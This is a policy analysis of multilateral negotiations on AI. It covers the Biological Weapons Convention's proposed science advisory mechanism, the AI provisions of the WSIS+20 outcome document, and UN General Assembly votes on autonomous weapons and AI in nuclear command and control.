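The convention prohibits everything relevant to biological weapons unless a state holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that this rule, which analysts call the general purpose criterion, covers even undiscovered pathogens and toxins. A weapon based on a virus designed with AI is therefore already illegal. But the same laboratory can often serve a vaccine programme or a weapons programme, so the parties also need to know what has become technically possible and what others are doing with it.

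Article XII requires the five-yearly review conferences to take new scientific developments into account. Between conferences, governments rely mainly on national papers and panels of invited experts. In *Panelists’ Recommendations* (2026), published by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, the biosecurity expert Cassidy Nelson contrasted this pace with that of AI developers, who update their models within weeks. When the Working Group met in August 2026, its chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, cited recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. He warned of a growing gap between such capabilities and governments' ability to prevent their misuse (CBW Events, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026). Khotcholava argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (2026)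 that the threats now also extend to agriculture and materiel.

Organisations outside the treaty already do some of this work. The research group RAND grades AI-enabled biological tools, such as protein-design algorithms, by risk. The biosecurity organisation IBBIS gives gene-synthesis companies an open-source basis for screening orders for dangerous sequences. UNIDIR (2026) describes both in its account of two expert meetings held alongside the August session. But a government that distrusts a foreign institute can dismiss its findings more easily than it could dismiss a report from a committee it had helped to appoint.

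### How the mechanism would work

The parties long disagreed about whether to create a body open to every state or a small expert panel. The BWC Working Group's draft of 1 October 2025 combines the two. Each state party could nominate one expert to a Review Group, which would meet for four days a year and produce a broad annual review. A Reporting Committee of up to 25 experts would then meet for six days a year and turn that review into findings and recommendations. The parties could also create temporary working groups of up to 15 people for subjects that need outside specialists.

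Members would serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. UNIDIR notes that the scientific advisory board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons works the same way and also has 25 members. The mechanism would only give advice, and its findings could be posted online and sent to governments by the treaty's support unit. The mechanism would need three new staff, so cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

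The rules for setting the body's agenda leave more room for obstruction. A review conference or special conference would choose broad themes by consensus, and the annual meeting of states parties could assign specific topics within them. A government that did not want experts to study AI could block it as a theme. It could also stop a temporary group on AI by objecting during a silence procedure. The mechanism would need renewal at the next review conference, where one government could end it by withholding consent.

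The draft also requires the experts to adopt their reports by consensus, "including different and any minority views". Dissenters could have their views recorded and let the report pass, or they could still refuse to approve it. In UNIDIR's August discussion, members of other advisory bodies said that openly recording dissent was often the more useful outcome. The chair had made a similar point in February, agreeing that scientific findings differ from political decisions.

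CBW Events describes several changes that delegates made in 2026.

| Design question | Draft of October 2025 | Agreed by the end of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the Reporting Committee | "Up to 25" in one passage, exactly 25 in another | Up to 25 |
| Timing of reports | Annual, to the meeting of states parties | Annual, to states parties, with a five-year compilation for the review conference |
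| Temporary groups | The parties create them through a silence procedure | They "may be established for a specific time" |
| Replacing a committee member | The president of the review conference appoints someone after consulting the parties | States parties decide at an informal meeting |

The agreement on annual reports was a gain, because some delegations had wanted only the review conference, held every five years, to consider reports. The phrase on temporary groups does not specify who would create them, a question delegates had disputed in February. This looks like constructive ambiguity, and it may only postpone the dispute until someone proposes a group on a sensitive subject.

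### How science became part of a package

The current talks follow an earlier failure. In 1994 a special conference set up the Ad Hoc Group, which went on to negotiate a binding protocol on verification and other measures. In 2001 the United States indicated that it could not agree to anything the group might produce. Several delegations wanted to continue, but the group worked by consensus, so its work stopped. In CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), Richard Guthrie recalls this because a few delegations now want all follow-up bodies to decide by consensus. He wonders how many of them know what their predecessors said about consensus when that rule stopped the protocol.

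Twenty years later, the United States helped restart the process. Under Secretary of State Bonnie Jenkins proposed a new working group at a 2021 meeting, according to CBW Events. The 2022 review conference created one and gave it seven subjects, including verification, scientific developments and international cooperation. The parties also decided to develop a cooperation mechanism and a science mechanism. They gave the group 15 meeting days a year from 2023 to 2026 and urged it to finish before the end of 2025.

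Neither paragraph makes one mechanism conditional on the other, but another part of the 2022 decision formally links them by requiring the group to adopt "a report, by consensus" at the end of its work. That report can go to the 2027 review conference or an earlier special conference.

Meyer tried the faster route in December 2024. According to an account reposted on Longterm Wiki, he warned delegates that "procrastination is the ally of stagnation" and then proposed establishing both mechanisms with provisional mandates. A special conference would have adopted the decision, so the mechanisms could have started work while talks on verification continued. The parties did not take this route. By August 2025, according to CBW Events, much of the material behind the proposal was in the chair's rolling text, and by October both mechanisms were annexes to the same draft report as the recommendations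 on verification.

The December 2025 session shows how one subject can delay another even when nobody intends it. Delegates read the chair's 29-page draft in order. CBW Events' *'Slow, slow, park, park, slow'* (2025) reports that after three days they had nearly reached the bottom of page 9. When the session closed on Friday, they were at the top of page 21, having spent almost all of that day's plenary on the cooperation mechanism. The science mechanism was in the next annex, so they apparently never reached it in that reading. The group adopted a procedural report that recorded little more than the meeting and the papers submitted.

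Meyer moved the science mechanism ahead of the cooperation mechanism for the extra session in February 2026. During the week, the share of text that delegates had accepted, formally or informally, rose from about 60 to 75 per cent. In August it passed 90 per cent. But on the first morning of that session, delegations declined to confirm in plenary several paragraphs they had accepted in informal consultations, and Meyer asked what purpose those consultations served.

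The tenth session is due to end on 11 December, and the annual meeting of states parties follows from 14 to 16 December. If the group adopts its report, the 2027 review conference must still approve the mechanisms, again by consensus. Meyer has warned that some measures may otherwise have to wait until the 2032 review conference. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that "the whole process risks imploding" without an agreement.

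### What governments want and what they hold back

The deepest dispute is over Article X, which gives parties the right to exchange materials, equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Some importing countries want a way to challenge refused export licences, while exporting countries want to keep the sovereign right to refuse transfers that might help a weapons programme. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up*, from NTI, a US organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, lists transfer controls among the most contested issues after the August session. Diplomats discuss them partly under the heading of "unilateral coercive measures", which essentially means trade and economic sanctions.

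| Government or group | What it seeks | What it resists or withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Some importing countries | Easier access to technology and a way to challenge export denials | Unrestricted national discretion over exports |
| Exporting countries | Freedom to refuse risky transfers | Outside review of those decisions |
| United States | Verification focused on Articles I and II | References to gender and geographical balance; money from donors that are not parties |
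| Russia | Consideration of its proposal on military laboratories abroad | The right of observers to address meetings |
| Iran | A ban on attacks on peaceful medical and biological facilities | Acceptance of several texts that others regard as settled |
| India | Equal treatment in verification and balanced funding rules | A trust fund shaped only by donors' concerns |
| China | Recognition of its Tianjin guidelines for scientists | Any verb weaker than "acknowledge" |
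| Netherlands | Permission for the EU to fund cooperation | Probably its own contribution, if the EU cannot contribute |

These demands come from debates on different parts of the draft, and few governments have openly said they will accept one part only in return for another. The Dutch position on funding comes closest to such a statement. But CBW Events reports that some delegates believe the science and cooperation mechanisms need equal prominence in the package. In August, negotiators reordered paragraphs so that the two decisions would mirror each other.

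It makes sense for a country that mainly wants access to technology to refuse to agree to the science mechanism first, because it would lose one of its means of pressing for the cooperation mechanism. Supporters of an autonomous-weapons treaty made a similar mistake in September 2026, when they accepted a weakened expert report before securing a mandate to negotiate.

The funding is also uneven. Under the October draft, all parties would pay for the science committee's meetings through their regular contributions, but cooperation projects would depend on a voluntary fund. India reminded delegates that regular contributions were originally meant to finance this fund too, and that the fund's supporters had given this up in search of consensus. A government in this position may well feel that it has already made a concession for the science mechanism and is still waiting for what it was promised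 in return.

Some disputes directly affect both mechanisms. They include the two that Meyer had set aside in August, over the role of consensus in the new bodies and the powers of the annual meeting of states parties. He later added sanctions to the list. By the end of the August session, negotiators had agreed on almost all of a paragraph about who would lead the science mechanism, but one of its two remaining brackets concerned consensus and had to wait for the general debate.

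The talks on verification add a further complication, because delegates agree that they should set up another working group on the subject but not on what it should cover. In February, the United States proposed that it focus on Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require states to destroy them or divert them to peaceful use. Many delegations resisted, and some wanted it to cover "all provisions of the Convention", including cooperation under Article X. Others insisted that only legally binding verification could work. A government's position on exports can therefore affect its position on inspections.

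### What the drafts contain on AI

The October 2025 draft's recommendations on science and its terms of reference for the science mechanism refer to "emerging and converging technologies" without naming artificial intelligence, gene synthesis or any other specific technique. The draft encourages states to watch such technologies, share views on their risks and opportunities, and scan for early signs of misuse. Most of this would be voluntary.

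That draft cannot show whether an earlier version named AI. The chair then circulated 14 more drafts between 1 December 2025 and 27 August 2026, according to the document list in CBW Events' *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group*. The group's published daily reports from February and August cover disagreements over single words, including "biannual", "distribution" and "acknowledge", but mention no dispute over AI. This makes a contested deletion like the one at the NPT conference unlikely, at least during those two sessions, though a quiet change in informal consultations is still possible.

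Leaving AI out of the text matters less here than it did at the NPT conference, because the general wording would still let the mechanism study AI. But supporters may later have to win agreement on AI as a theme. To avoid this, Nelson proposed in UNIDIR's collection that the decision creating the mechanism also set its first broad theme as the convergence of AI and the life sciences. That would save time, but it would also give governments one more sentence to dispute in a nearly complete text.

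### The American proposal for AI verification

In a speech to the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025, President Trump said the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the convention by developing an AI verification system that every country could trust. He gave no technical details.

The proposal seems to have had little effect on the negotiations. CBW Events' reports from the 2026 sessions describe the American positions on verification but don't mention an AI system, or any support for or opposition to the idea. The disputes were about older questions, such as which articles to verify and whether the measures must be legally binding. In August the United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding".

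The parties could examine such a system without mentioning it in the text. Under the October draft, the new verification group would consider scientific developments that might allow new measures, and states could organise voluntary trials with industry. Nelson calls this a "digital" verification exercise and suggests that the science mechanism could help with it.

UNIDIR describes experiments in which researchers at two universities in Hamburg are training an AI model to recognise when a bacterial strain's "fingerprint" differs from the expected one. This could reveal that someone has replaced a harmless strain in an industrial plant with one that produces a dangerous agent. But AI would not be enough, because the model needs data from inside the plant and the BWC gives inspectors no right to collect it. The project also has to protect the company's confidential information.

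Another team, from the research organisation VERTIC and King's College London, mapped possible routes from acquiring an agent to making a weapon and identified signs that monitors might observe along the way. The team compared these routes with the information that states already share under the convention's confidence-building measures and found practical gaps. Software could analyse this information faster but could not supply what governments had left out, so an AI system would still depend on an agreement about access and declarations, which the parties have failed to reach since 2001.

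### Linkage or opposition to the mechanism itself

Some governments may dislike the science mechanism and find it convenient to let other disputes hold it up, which could also explain the delay. When negotiators discuss the science text separately, they should make quick progress if linkage to other disputes is the main cause, but find serious obstacles within the text if opposition is.

The August 2026 session mostly supports the first explanation. The plenary reviewed the remaining science paragraphs fairly quickly. Then, in three days, a small group led by Pakistan helped settle the reporting schedule, the wording on temporary groups, the topics for the Review Group and the composition of the committee. The group on the cooperation fund produced new wording on contributions but no consensus. In the talks on cooperation and sanctions, a facilitator told delegates that there were still "deeply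 held views", according to a United Nations transcript.

A year earlier, in August 2025, most speakers had already backed the rolling text's suggestions for a science mechanism at least in principle, CBW Events reports. Russia submitted one paper on the "fundamental principles" of the future science mechanism and another on the cooperation mechanism. Russia would have had less reason to submit the first paper if it wanted no science mechanism at all, although it could also have used the paper to argue for a weak one.

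The opposition account is more convincing as an explanation of the dispute over the mechanism's terms. Governments can accept a science body in principle and still make it slow or easy to control. In February, some delegations wanted reports to require consensus, some wanted only review conferences to be able to create temporary groups, and one option would have let a government choose the replacement for an expert it had nominated. Each of these restrictions would make it harder to create the kind of body that the International Science Council's *Strengthening science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) argues for, which would be independent and able to draw on additional expertise as needed. The dispute over consensus is partly about whether the experts could publish a conclusion that one government disliked.

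The December 2024 attempt to set up the science and cooperation mechanisms separately from verification failed, so the link to verification cannot be the whole explanation. But this evidence is limited, because the attempt kept the two mechanisms together. The parties have never had to decide on the science mechanism alone, which would be the clearest way to find out who opposes it.

Some delays have little to do with either explanation. In August, the United States was the only delegation that would not join a consensus on wording about the geographical and gender balance of experts. It had earlier wanted to remove all such references. Its objection to this part of the science text was not necessarily an objection to scientific advice. Diplomats also change posts every few years, and Guthrie estimates that only a handful of those present in February had attended the briefings on scientific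 advice that organisations gave before the 2022 conference. He thought several speakers clearly had no experience of how such advice works.

CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions. A week before the August session, their ministers agreed to cooperate more closely in several forums, including the BWC. In December 2025, Iran had repeatedly reopened points on which no other delegation agreed with it. Neither country is on record as rejecting the science mechanism outright. The American objections show that different delegations hold out on different paragraphs.

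Linkage to other disputes therefore better explains why the mechanism does not yet exist, though opposition to the mechanism may explain some of the limits on what it could do. Individual delegates have begun to ask whether another forum would work better. Guthrie suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. It has no equivalent to Article X, so governments would not have to balance a science body against a cooperation body. But a body under the Protocol would probably focus on investigating alleged attacks, and would have a weaker basis for studying how AI might help someone develop a weapon.

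## Which AI commitments survived in the WSIS+20 outcome

On 17 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/173, the *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly*, which has four paragraphs on AI. No government formally objected. The resolution concluded WSIS+20, the twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society, which met in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005 to set goals for internet access and debate who should govern the internet. Governments promised to help developing countries with AI skills and computing, called for a fellowship for officials, and noted plans for a UN scientific panel on AI. Negotiators had weakened several of these provisions but removed only one AI paragraph outright. The WSIS+20 drafts are a useful contrast to the NPT negotiations five months later, in which the president gave up his paragraph on human control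 of nuclear weapons.

### Six versions of the AI paragraphs

The UN ambassadors of Albania and Kenya wrote the drafts as co-facilitators, a role much like that of a chair. Their first text, which the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU) circulated as the *Zero Draft of the WSIS+20 Outcome Document* (2025), had six paragraphs on AI. The UN General Assembly (2025) drafts of 7 November (Rev.1) and 3 December (Rev.2) each had five, and those of 11 December (Rev.3) and 13 December (Rev.4) each had four. The wording of Rev.4's four AI paragraphs is almost identical in the adopted resolution. The labels in the table describe changes from the previous draft.

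| Subject | Zero Draft | Rev.1 | Rev.2 | Rev.3 | Rev.4 and adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Concern about AI's effects on work, the environment, rights and information; general wording on "emerging technologies" | Deletion: AI paragraph gone, general wording kept | Addition: a "human-centric approach" to digital technologies | No change | No change |
| Human rights | Safeguards against harm from "digital and emerging technologies"; AI also named as a concern | Deletion: AI no longer named, safeguards kept | No change | Generalisation: human rights law becomes international law, including human rights law | No change |
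| Capacity building | Existing UN resources for research and tailored assistance | Substitution: training partnerships and access to AI applications | Addition: help with developing AI models | No change | No change |
| Fellowship for officials | Secretary-General to launch it, alongside a research programme | No change | Substitution: an inter-agency group replaces the Secretary-General | Generalisation: "targeted capacity building" for officials | Substitution: the fellowship returns |
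| Computing access | Nothing | Addition: capacity in high-performance computing | Addition: open models, open training data and "compute" | No change | No change |
| New institutions | Welcome for a UN scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI | Deletion: the panel's "balanced geographic representation" | Addition: panel to be "within the United Nations" | No change | Substitution: "note" replaces "welcome" for the panel only |
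| Global Digital Compact | "Reaffirm" its approach to AI | No change | No change | No change | Substitution: "note" replaces "reaffirm" |

Other paragraphs address most of the concerns in the deleted paragraph on AI's possible harms, so its removal mattered less. The adopted text mentions that AI may displace some jobs, and Rev.4 listed AI's rapid growth among the causes of concern about energy, water and the climate. The passages on human rights and information integrity cover "digital and emerging technologies" in general. A marked-up UN General Assembly comparison of the first two drafts shows cuts throughout, including a net loss of 16 paragraphs before the AI section, so the co-facilitators may have cut the AI paragraph just to shorten the document. The Zero Draft's sentence on jobs mentioned only displacement, but by Rev.2 the co-facilitators had made it more positive by adding that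 AI would create new jobs.

In Rev.4, the co-facilitators made small but deliberate changes of verb. In UN documents, governments "reaffirm" a commitment to renew it and "welcome" a development to approve of it, but "note" expresses neither approval nor disapproval. The co-facilitators replaced a stronger verb with "note" for the AI approach in the Global Digital Compact, a set of digital commitments that the Assembly adopted in 2024 after voting to set aside a late Russian amendment. They made the same change for the Compact's approach to data governance, and replaced "acknowledge" with "note" for the UN human rights office's advice on technology.

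The fellowship changed the most. The co-facilitators first asked the Secretary-General to launch it, then gave the task to a working group of UN agencies, and in Rev.3 only "encouraged" the agencies to map existing training and fill the gaps. CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document* reports that some governments considered the fellowship and research programmes important, while others worried about duplicating existing work. In Rev.4 the fellowship returned, "call upon" replaced "encourage", and the phrase "within existing mandates and resources" disappeared. These changes suggest a trade in which supporters of AI training got a firmer fellowship and opponents of the Compact got weaker verbs, though no published account confirms this.

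Developing countries got less than they wanted. According to Global Partners Digital's *WSIS+20* (2025), the Group of 77, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries, sought stronger commitments on AI capacity building and technology transfer. The European Union and others preferred to keep the WSIS framework technologically neutral and consistent with the Global Digital Compact. The outcome relies on existing UN bodies, which is mostly in line with the approach of the European Union and its allies.

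### The final week

The fullest account of the closing talks is *WSIS+20*, a CircleID essay by Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a former board member of ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names. The co-facilitators revised the early drafts after public consultations, but governments excluded outsiders from the final negotiations, so Kleinwächter presumably relied on people who attended them.

Governments started the final negotiations on Tuesday 9 December. Most seemed fairly satisfied with Rev.2 until they began going through its 20 pages line by line. By Thursday they had put most of the 127 paragraphs in brackets. The NPT conference ran into the same problem the following May.

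The co-facilitators then tried a silence procedure on Rev.3, which they dated Thursday at 8 pm. The negotiators met again at 3 pm on Friday, so governments had at most 19 hours to consult their capitals and object. A handful of governments broke the silence and challenged 55 of the 127 paragraphs. The United States announced that it could not support the document.

The silence procedure failed here because it covered a whole package. When CCW parties used one to choose a conference president in 2026, each government had to consider only one name. With Rev.3, a government had to accept every paragraph, so disliking one was reason enough to object. The attempt may still have helped, because it reduced the open paragraphs from more than half of the text to about 43 per cent and showed the co-facilitators which governments they had to satisfy. They spoke separately with those governments, then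 changed three of the four AI paragraphs in Rev.4. Those three were therefore probably among the 55.

Several governments also opposed Rev.4. The president of the General Assembly, Annalena Baerbock, then worked out a compromise overnight and presented it on Tuesday morning, as the ministerial meeting began. She left the AI paragraphs unchanged from Rev.4 but changed a passage on the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting of governments, companies and civil society that the resolution made permanent. Some governments had wanted a separate governmental segment at the forum. The final text instead calls for a dialogue among governments that all other participants can join.

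Baerbock's intervention gave governments little time to reopen the text, and some resented it. Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025), a summary of the meeting that adopted the text, reports that India, Iran, Israel and the Group of 77 criticised the transparency of the process. Israel also complained of bias and incompetence.

It was unclear until the last afternoon whether the United States would accept the result. After seeing Rev.3, it had indicated it would probably call for a vote. The threat was credible because the United States had voted against a related resolution at a UN commission in Geneva in April. Leading American technology organisations wrote to the State Department in support of the Internet Governance Forum and the participation of non-governmental groups in internet policy. On Wednesday the United States spoke last and said it would not ask for a vote. The UN General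 Assembly record lists the resolution as "adopted without vote".

### Who objected without blocking

At the meeting that adopted the outcome, governments explained what they did not accept. Digital Watch is the main source for the objections below, and CircleID reports what Russia objected to.

| Government | What it objected to | Form of objection and reason |
|---|---|---|
| United States | References to the Compact, the UN AI panel, AI fellowships and research programmes, disinformation and hate speech | Disassociated itself from various provisions; opposed international governance of the internet, UN bureaucracy and threats to free speech |
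| Iran | Human rights section | Disassociated itself; said the subject exceeded the WSIS mandate and lacked consensus |
| Argentina | The Compact, the UN's 2030 development agenda, and wording on gender and disinformation | Distanced itself; considered these outside the WSIS mandate |
| Russia | Role of the UN human rights office | Welcomed adoption but distanced itself from certain provisions |
| Saudi Arabia | References to sexual violence and reproductive health; the term "community networks" | Entered reservations; called the first outside the scope of WSIS and the second undefined |
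| Ukraine | Paragraph against unilateral economic measures | Entered a reservation; considered sanctions legitimate if they comply with international law |
| Nigeria | References to sexual violence and reproductive health | Said it would interpret them according to national law and norms |
| Group of 77 and China | Weak wording on sanctions; no reference to common but differentiated responsibilities | Expressed regret |

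The summary does not make clear whether the United States formally disassociated itself from each provision it opposed. The Group of 77 does not seem to have disassociated itself from anything. Its main complaint was that negotiators had left out the principle that countries share responsibilities but richer ones do more. Disassociation lets a government reject a paragraph but not add one, so it is much more useful to governments that want less in a text than to those that want more.

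Disassociation let the United States object to the AI panel without stopping the other 192 members from adopting the paragraph. If other governments later cite the resolution as evidence that everyone supports the panel, the United States can point to its statement of disassociation. This reduces the harm it expects from the paragraph. In the earlier numerical example, the same kind of reduction allows a clause to survive an objection that would otherwise lead to its deletion.

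Supporters can also accept weaker verbs without gaining the objector's agreement. The United States opposed the references to the Compact and the panel even after the co-facilitators had weakened both verbs. They kept "welcome" for the Global Dialogue, which does not appear in the summary of American objections. This suggests that the United States asked for the changes in Rev.4, though Argentina also rejected the Compact and might have asked for one of them. If the United States did ask, it obtained weaker wording and still opposed the references.

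Iran went further than disowning individual paragraphs by declaring the whole outcome voluntary. It said it was not committed to any part that conflicted with its laws, policies, culture or national priorities, including the paragraph calling on states to refrain from internet shutdowns. This disclaimer is so broad that others can hardly tell what Iran accepted.

Disassociation works best when others can carry out a provision without the objecting state. UN agencies can run a fellowship for officials even if the United States disapproves. At the NPT conference, by contrast, only nuclear-armed states could have acted on the commitment to human control. If Russia had disassociated itself, the commitment would have stayed in the document, but without a promise from one of the governments that mattered most.

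### Four explanations for why AI stayed in the text

The AI commitments survived partly because the co-facilitators avoided the hardest subjects. Kleinwächter praises them for not emphasizing cybercrime, autonomous weapons and other disputes, and notes that the outcome ignores the military use of AI. They had therefore left out the most divisive AI questions before bargaining over the final text began.

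The AI provisions that survived were largely about development aid. Two of the four paragraphs concern training, partnerships and access to computing, and none of the four restricts how a government or company develops AI. The countries with the most advanced AI therefore gave up little by accepting them. If the focus on aid explains why these provisions survived, those on aid should have fared better than those on risk and governance, and they generally did. The Zero Draft did not mention access to computing, which was later added and expanded to include open models and training data. Meanwhile, the paragraph on AI's harms was removed, and the references to the Compact and the panel were weakened.

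But aid can be hard to agree on. Disputes over foreign assistance and export controls are a major reason the BWC still has no science body. In the WSIS+20 talks, the Group of 77 wanted new ways to finance digital development and the United States opposed them. They settled for an internal task force of UN agencies to study the gaps. The AI provisions were probably easier to accept because they relied on existing UN capacities and promised no new money. Even so, the United States objected to the fellowship as bureaucracy. Some language unrelated to aid also survived, including a sentence on the need "to ensure human oversight of technology", which stayed the same in all six versions.

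The resolution's non-binding status is also a weak explanation by itself, because governments fight over NPT final documents, which are not binding either. Unlike those documents, the WSIS+20 outcome has no underlying treaty whose interpretation it could affect. A government could therefore disown a paragraph with little harm to itself, and expect few legal consequences if it didn't.

The resolution has effects within the UN. The Secretariat estimated that carrying it out would cost $1,429,100 and require six posts. Almost $1.27 million of this was for the department that hosts the Internet Governance Forum's secretariat, so little was probably for AI. The AI working group did receive a task, to report on its training initiatives at the first Global Dialogue in 2026. The United States might have had less reason to oppose the fellowship if the paragraph had been purely symbolic.

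The possibility of a vote probably mattered more. Governments had agreed to hold the review under the General Assembly's ordinary rules, so a majority could have adopted the text over an objection. In the earlier example, the objector won by threatening to leave the majority without a document, but that threat doesn't work if the majority is willing to vote. Forcing a vote would leave the objector with both the document containing the clause (−2) and the criticism (−1), a total of −3, so it does better to let the text pass and disassociate itself. The Group of 77 alone had enough members to win a vote, so an American objection could have prevented consensus, but the resolution would probably still have passed.

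Although the document could have been adopted by a vote, the co-facilitators still made concessions that a majority would not have needed. They weakened the references to the Compact and the panel, and from Rev.3 onwards they stopped naming the Compact in the preamble. The majority evidently valued consensus, perhaps because a large American vote against the outcome would have weakened support for WSIS and the Internet Governance Forum.

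Earlier agreement best explains which subjects remained. Kleinwächter observes that the chapters on AI, data and human rights largely repeat what governments had decided elsewhere. The sentences on human oversight, open models, computing, and the AI panel and dialogue closely follow the Compact. The fellowship seems to have had no such precedent, and the co-facilitators rewrote it in three of their four revisions. This fits the idea that new technology clauses are vulnerable because negotiators have no agreed language to reuse.

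But agreed language did more to keep the subject in the text than to keep the commitment strong. The panel and the dialogue both came from the Compact, yet governments "welcomed" only the dialogue. They also dropped the strong verb from the reference to the Compact itself, little more than a year after the Assembly had adopted the Compact. In Geneva the following year, the CCW's expert group also narrowed or removed wording that some participants regarded as agreed. A government can treat an earlier text as a mistake, especially if its leadership has changed since, as it had in the United States.

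### Why the explanations are hard to separate

The four explanations overlap too much to tell apart from a single negotiation. The provisions on AI training were a form of aid, followed earlier language, bound no state and came before a body that could vote. Any one of these features might have been enough to save them, or several might have been needed together. Contested wording on gender and human rights also survived, which suggests that the General Assembly's procedures protected more than the AI provisions. But much of that wording also had precedents, which could explain its survival instead.

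Earlier agreement and the focus on aid help explain why negotiators kept these particular AI provisions, while the possibility of a vote and the use of disassociation better explain why the whole document survived American opposition.

A clearer test would be a clause with only some of these advantages, such as a limit on advanced AI negotiated in the General Assembly, which can decide by majority vote, or an AI training programme negotiated in a forum where any state can block it. The NPT and CCW talks are weaker tests because they differed from WSIS+20 in both subject and decision-making.

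Because the negotiations were private, it is also unknown whether the United States would have called for a vote if the co-facilitators had kept "reaffirm" and "welcome". The two weaker verbs may have helped preserve the consensus, but if the United States would not have called for a vote either way, supporters of the Compact and the panel weakened their own text unnecessarily.

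## What changes when no single state can block

The AI paragraphs in the WSIS+20 talks required little of any government, and the body considering them could also vote, so it is hard to say which of these kept them in the text. The General Assembly's disarmament resolutions are a better test of the consensus rule's effect. They cover both subjects on which negotiators lost wording in 2026, autonomous weapons and human control of nuclear weapons, and the Assembly can adopt them even if a government objects. If the consensus rule caused the losses, similar wording should pass there. The recorded votes also show which governments oppose the wording, which outsiders usually can't see when talks are closed.

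### The votes on military AI

The General Assembly's First Committee, where all 193 members discuss disarmament, votes on draft resolutions each autumn. The full Assembly usually votes on them again in December. The 2025 counts below come from Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025*, and Human Rights Watch (2024) lists the states that withheld support in 2024.

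| Resolution | For | Against | Abstaining | Votes of leading military powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Russia against; China, India and Israel abstained |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Russia and the United States against |
| AI in the military domain, 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | Russia, the United States and Israel against |
| AI in nuclear command and control, 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea against; China, India and Pakistan abstained |

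No nuclear-armed state voted for the nuclear resolution. RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, summarises their reasons, none of which is an argument for letting a machine decide to launch. Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to discuss the subject before the nuclear-weapon states had done so among themselves. Britain, France and the United States complained that the text left out the potential benefits of AI for command systems, and China made a similar argument. Pakistan wanted the text to cover more risks and to recognise that nuclear states run their systems differently.

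At least 49 states voted for the general resolution on military AI but not for the nuclear one. Both resolutions are about AI, so their hesitation over the nuclear one probably had more to do with nuclear deterrence than with the technology.

The United States voted for a resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed a similar one in 2025, warning of "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology, as Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The United States also switched from support to opposition on autonomous weapons. The Assembly's rules were the same in both years, so they cannot explain the new opposition, but they do explain why it had so little effect on the result. The CCW's parties had no such protection against a single state's opposition when they negotiated their mandate in November 2026.

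In 2026 the resolution on autonomous weapons had 163 supporters, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Support in the Assembly has hardly changed in three years, but in roughly the last year of that period the number of states ready to negotiate binding rules rose from 42 to as many as 98. A vote for the resolution is therefore a poor guide to whether a government wants a treaty.

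### Majority texts can be strong or weak

The nuclear text, resolution 80/23, goes further than any of the NPT drafts, the strongest of which covered only decisions to employ nuclear weapons. According to the operative paragraphs reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the Assembly "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, until states have eliminated the weapons. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish national policies affirming the principle.

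The explanations of vote partly clarify what happened at the NPT conference five months later. Britain, France and the United States had wanted the text to mention AI's benefits, and the president may have been answering their complaint when he added a line on benefits to his third version of the paragraph. Russia's objection was about where states should discuss the subject, so no rewording could have met it. That fits the reports that name Russia as the paragraph's opponent, but the other three states, all nuclear powers, had recently voted against a similar demand and might have welcomed the deletion.

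The resolution on autonomous weapons is much weaker. It calls on CCW parties to work towards completing their set of elements "with a view to future negotiation". Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) calls this a modest approach and criticises the text for merely encouraging "further exchanges". The 2024 resolution had at least set up two days of consultations in New York in May 2025, which 96 states attended. Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian diplomat behind these resolutions, told Arms Control Today (*UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*) that the Assembly should build momentum for regulation while the expert group moved towards negotiations.

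Austria and its co-sponsors did not need to be so careful. With only six votes against, they could have lost a hundred supporters to abstention and still won. They evidently wanted a very large majority and did not want to undercut the talks in Geneva. The sponsors of the nuclear resolution instead accepted 44 abstentions for a firmer text. Majority rule lets sponsors choose between firmer wording and broader support, but those who choose broader support may end up with wording not much stronger than a consensus forum would produce. The CCW's mandate of November 2026, to "elaborate" an instrument, arguably went further than the Assembly's resolution the year before.

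Firmer wording has not yet led to much action. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that the general resolution on military AI produced a three-day "informal exchange" in Geneva in June 2026, the first such gathering under UN auspices.

### Which paragraphs a veto would have removed

Assembly members can ask for a separate vote on any paragraph of a draft. In December 2025, opponents asked for votes on 27 paragraphs of the three AI resolutions, and Reaching Critical Will lists the results. All 27 passed, although 19 drew at least one vote against, and six of those drew exactly one.

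If every "no" vote had been a formal objection in a consensus forum, the three resolutions would have lost 19 paragraphs. That figure is an upper limit, because a state that loses a vote isn't blamed for wrecking the document, and some of these governments would have stayed silent if objecting had meant the end of the text. Opponents also picked the paragraphs they disliked most. Even so, the result roughly matches the earlier arithmetic, in which a few scattered objections can remove a lot of text under consensus and almost none under majority rule.

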